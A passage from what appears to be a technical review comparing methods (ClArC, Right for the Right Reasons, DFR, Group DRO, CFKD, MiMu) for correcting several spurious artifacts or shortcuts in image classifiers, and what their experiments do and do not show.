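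The ClArC group's tests with several artifacts do not settle whether this trade-off occurs. When they corrected plasters, skin markers and reflections together, they added only reflections to the test images, so the results do not show what happened with the other two. Their test of successive corrections found no such trade-off, but it used Right for the Right Reasons instead of ClArC.

ClArC has one practical advantage when data are scarce, which is that it only needs images with and without each artifact, regardless of whether the other artifact is present. Two artifacts and two classes give eight groups, and if each artifact misleads independently in 2 per cent of 1,000 images, both are expected to mislead in only 0.4 images. DFR cannot build a balanced set from that, and Group DRO has no such images to train on. CFKD's inventors expect it to cope with several artifacts too, since different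 counterfactuals of one image can reveal different shortcuts, but their experiments target one artifact at a time.

How shortcuts interact during training is less clear. *MiMu* (2025) suggests that a weak shortcut may make a model rely less on a strong one, but says the effect of such interactions is unknown. Its method aims to mitigate several shortcuts in transformers rather than eliminate them.
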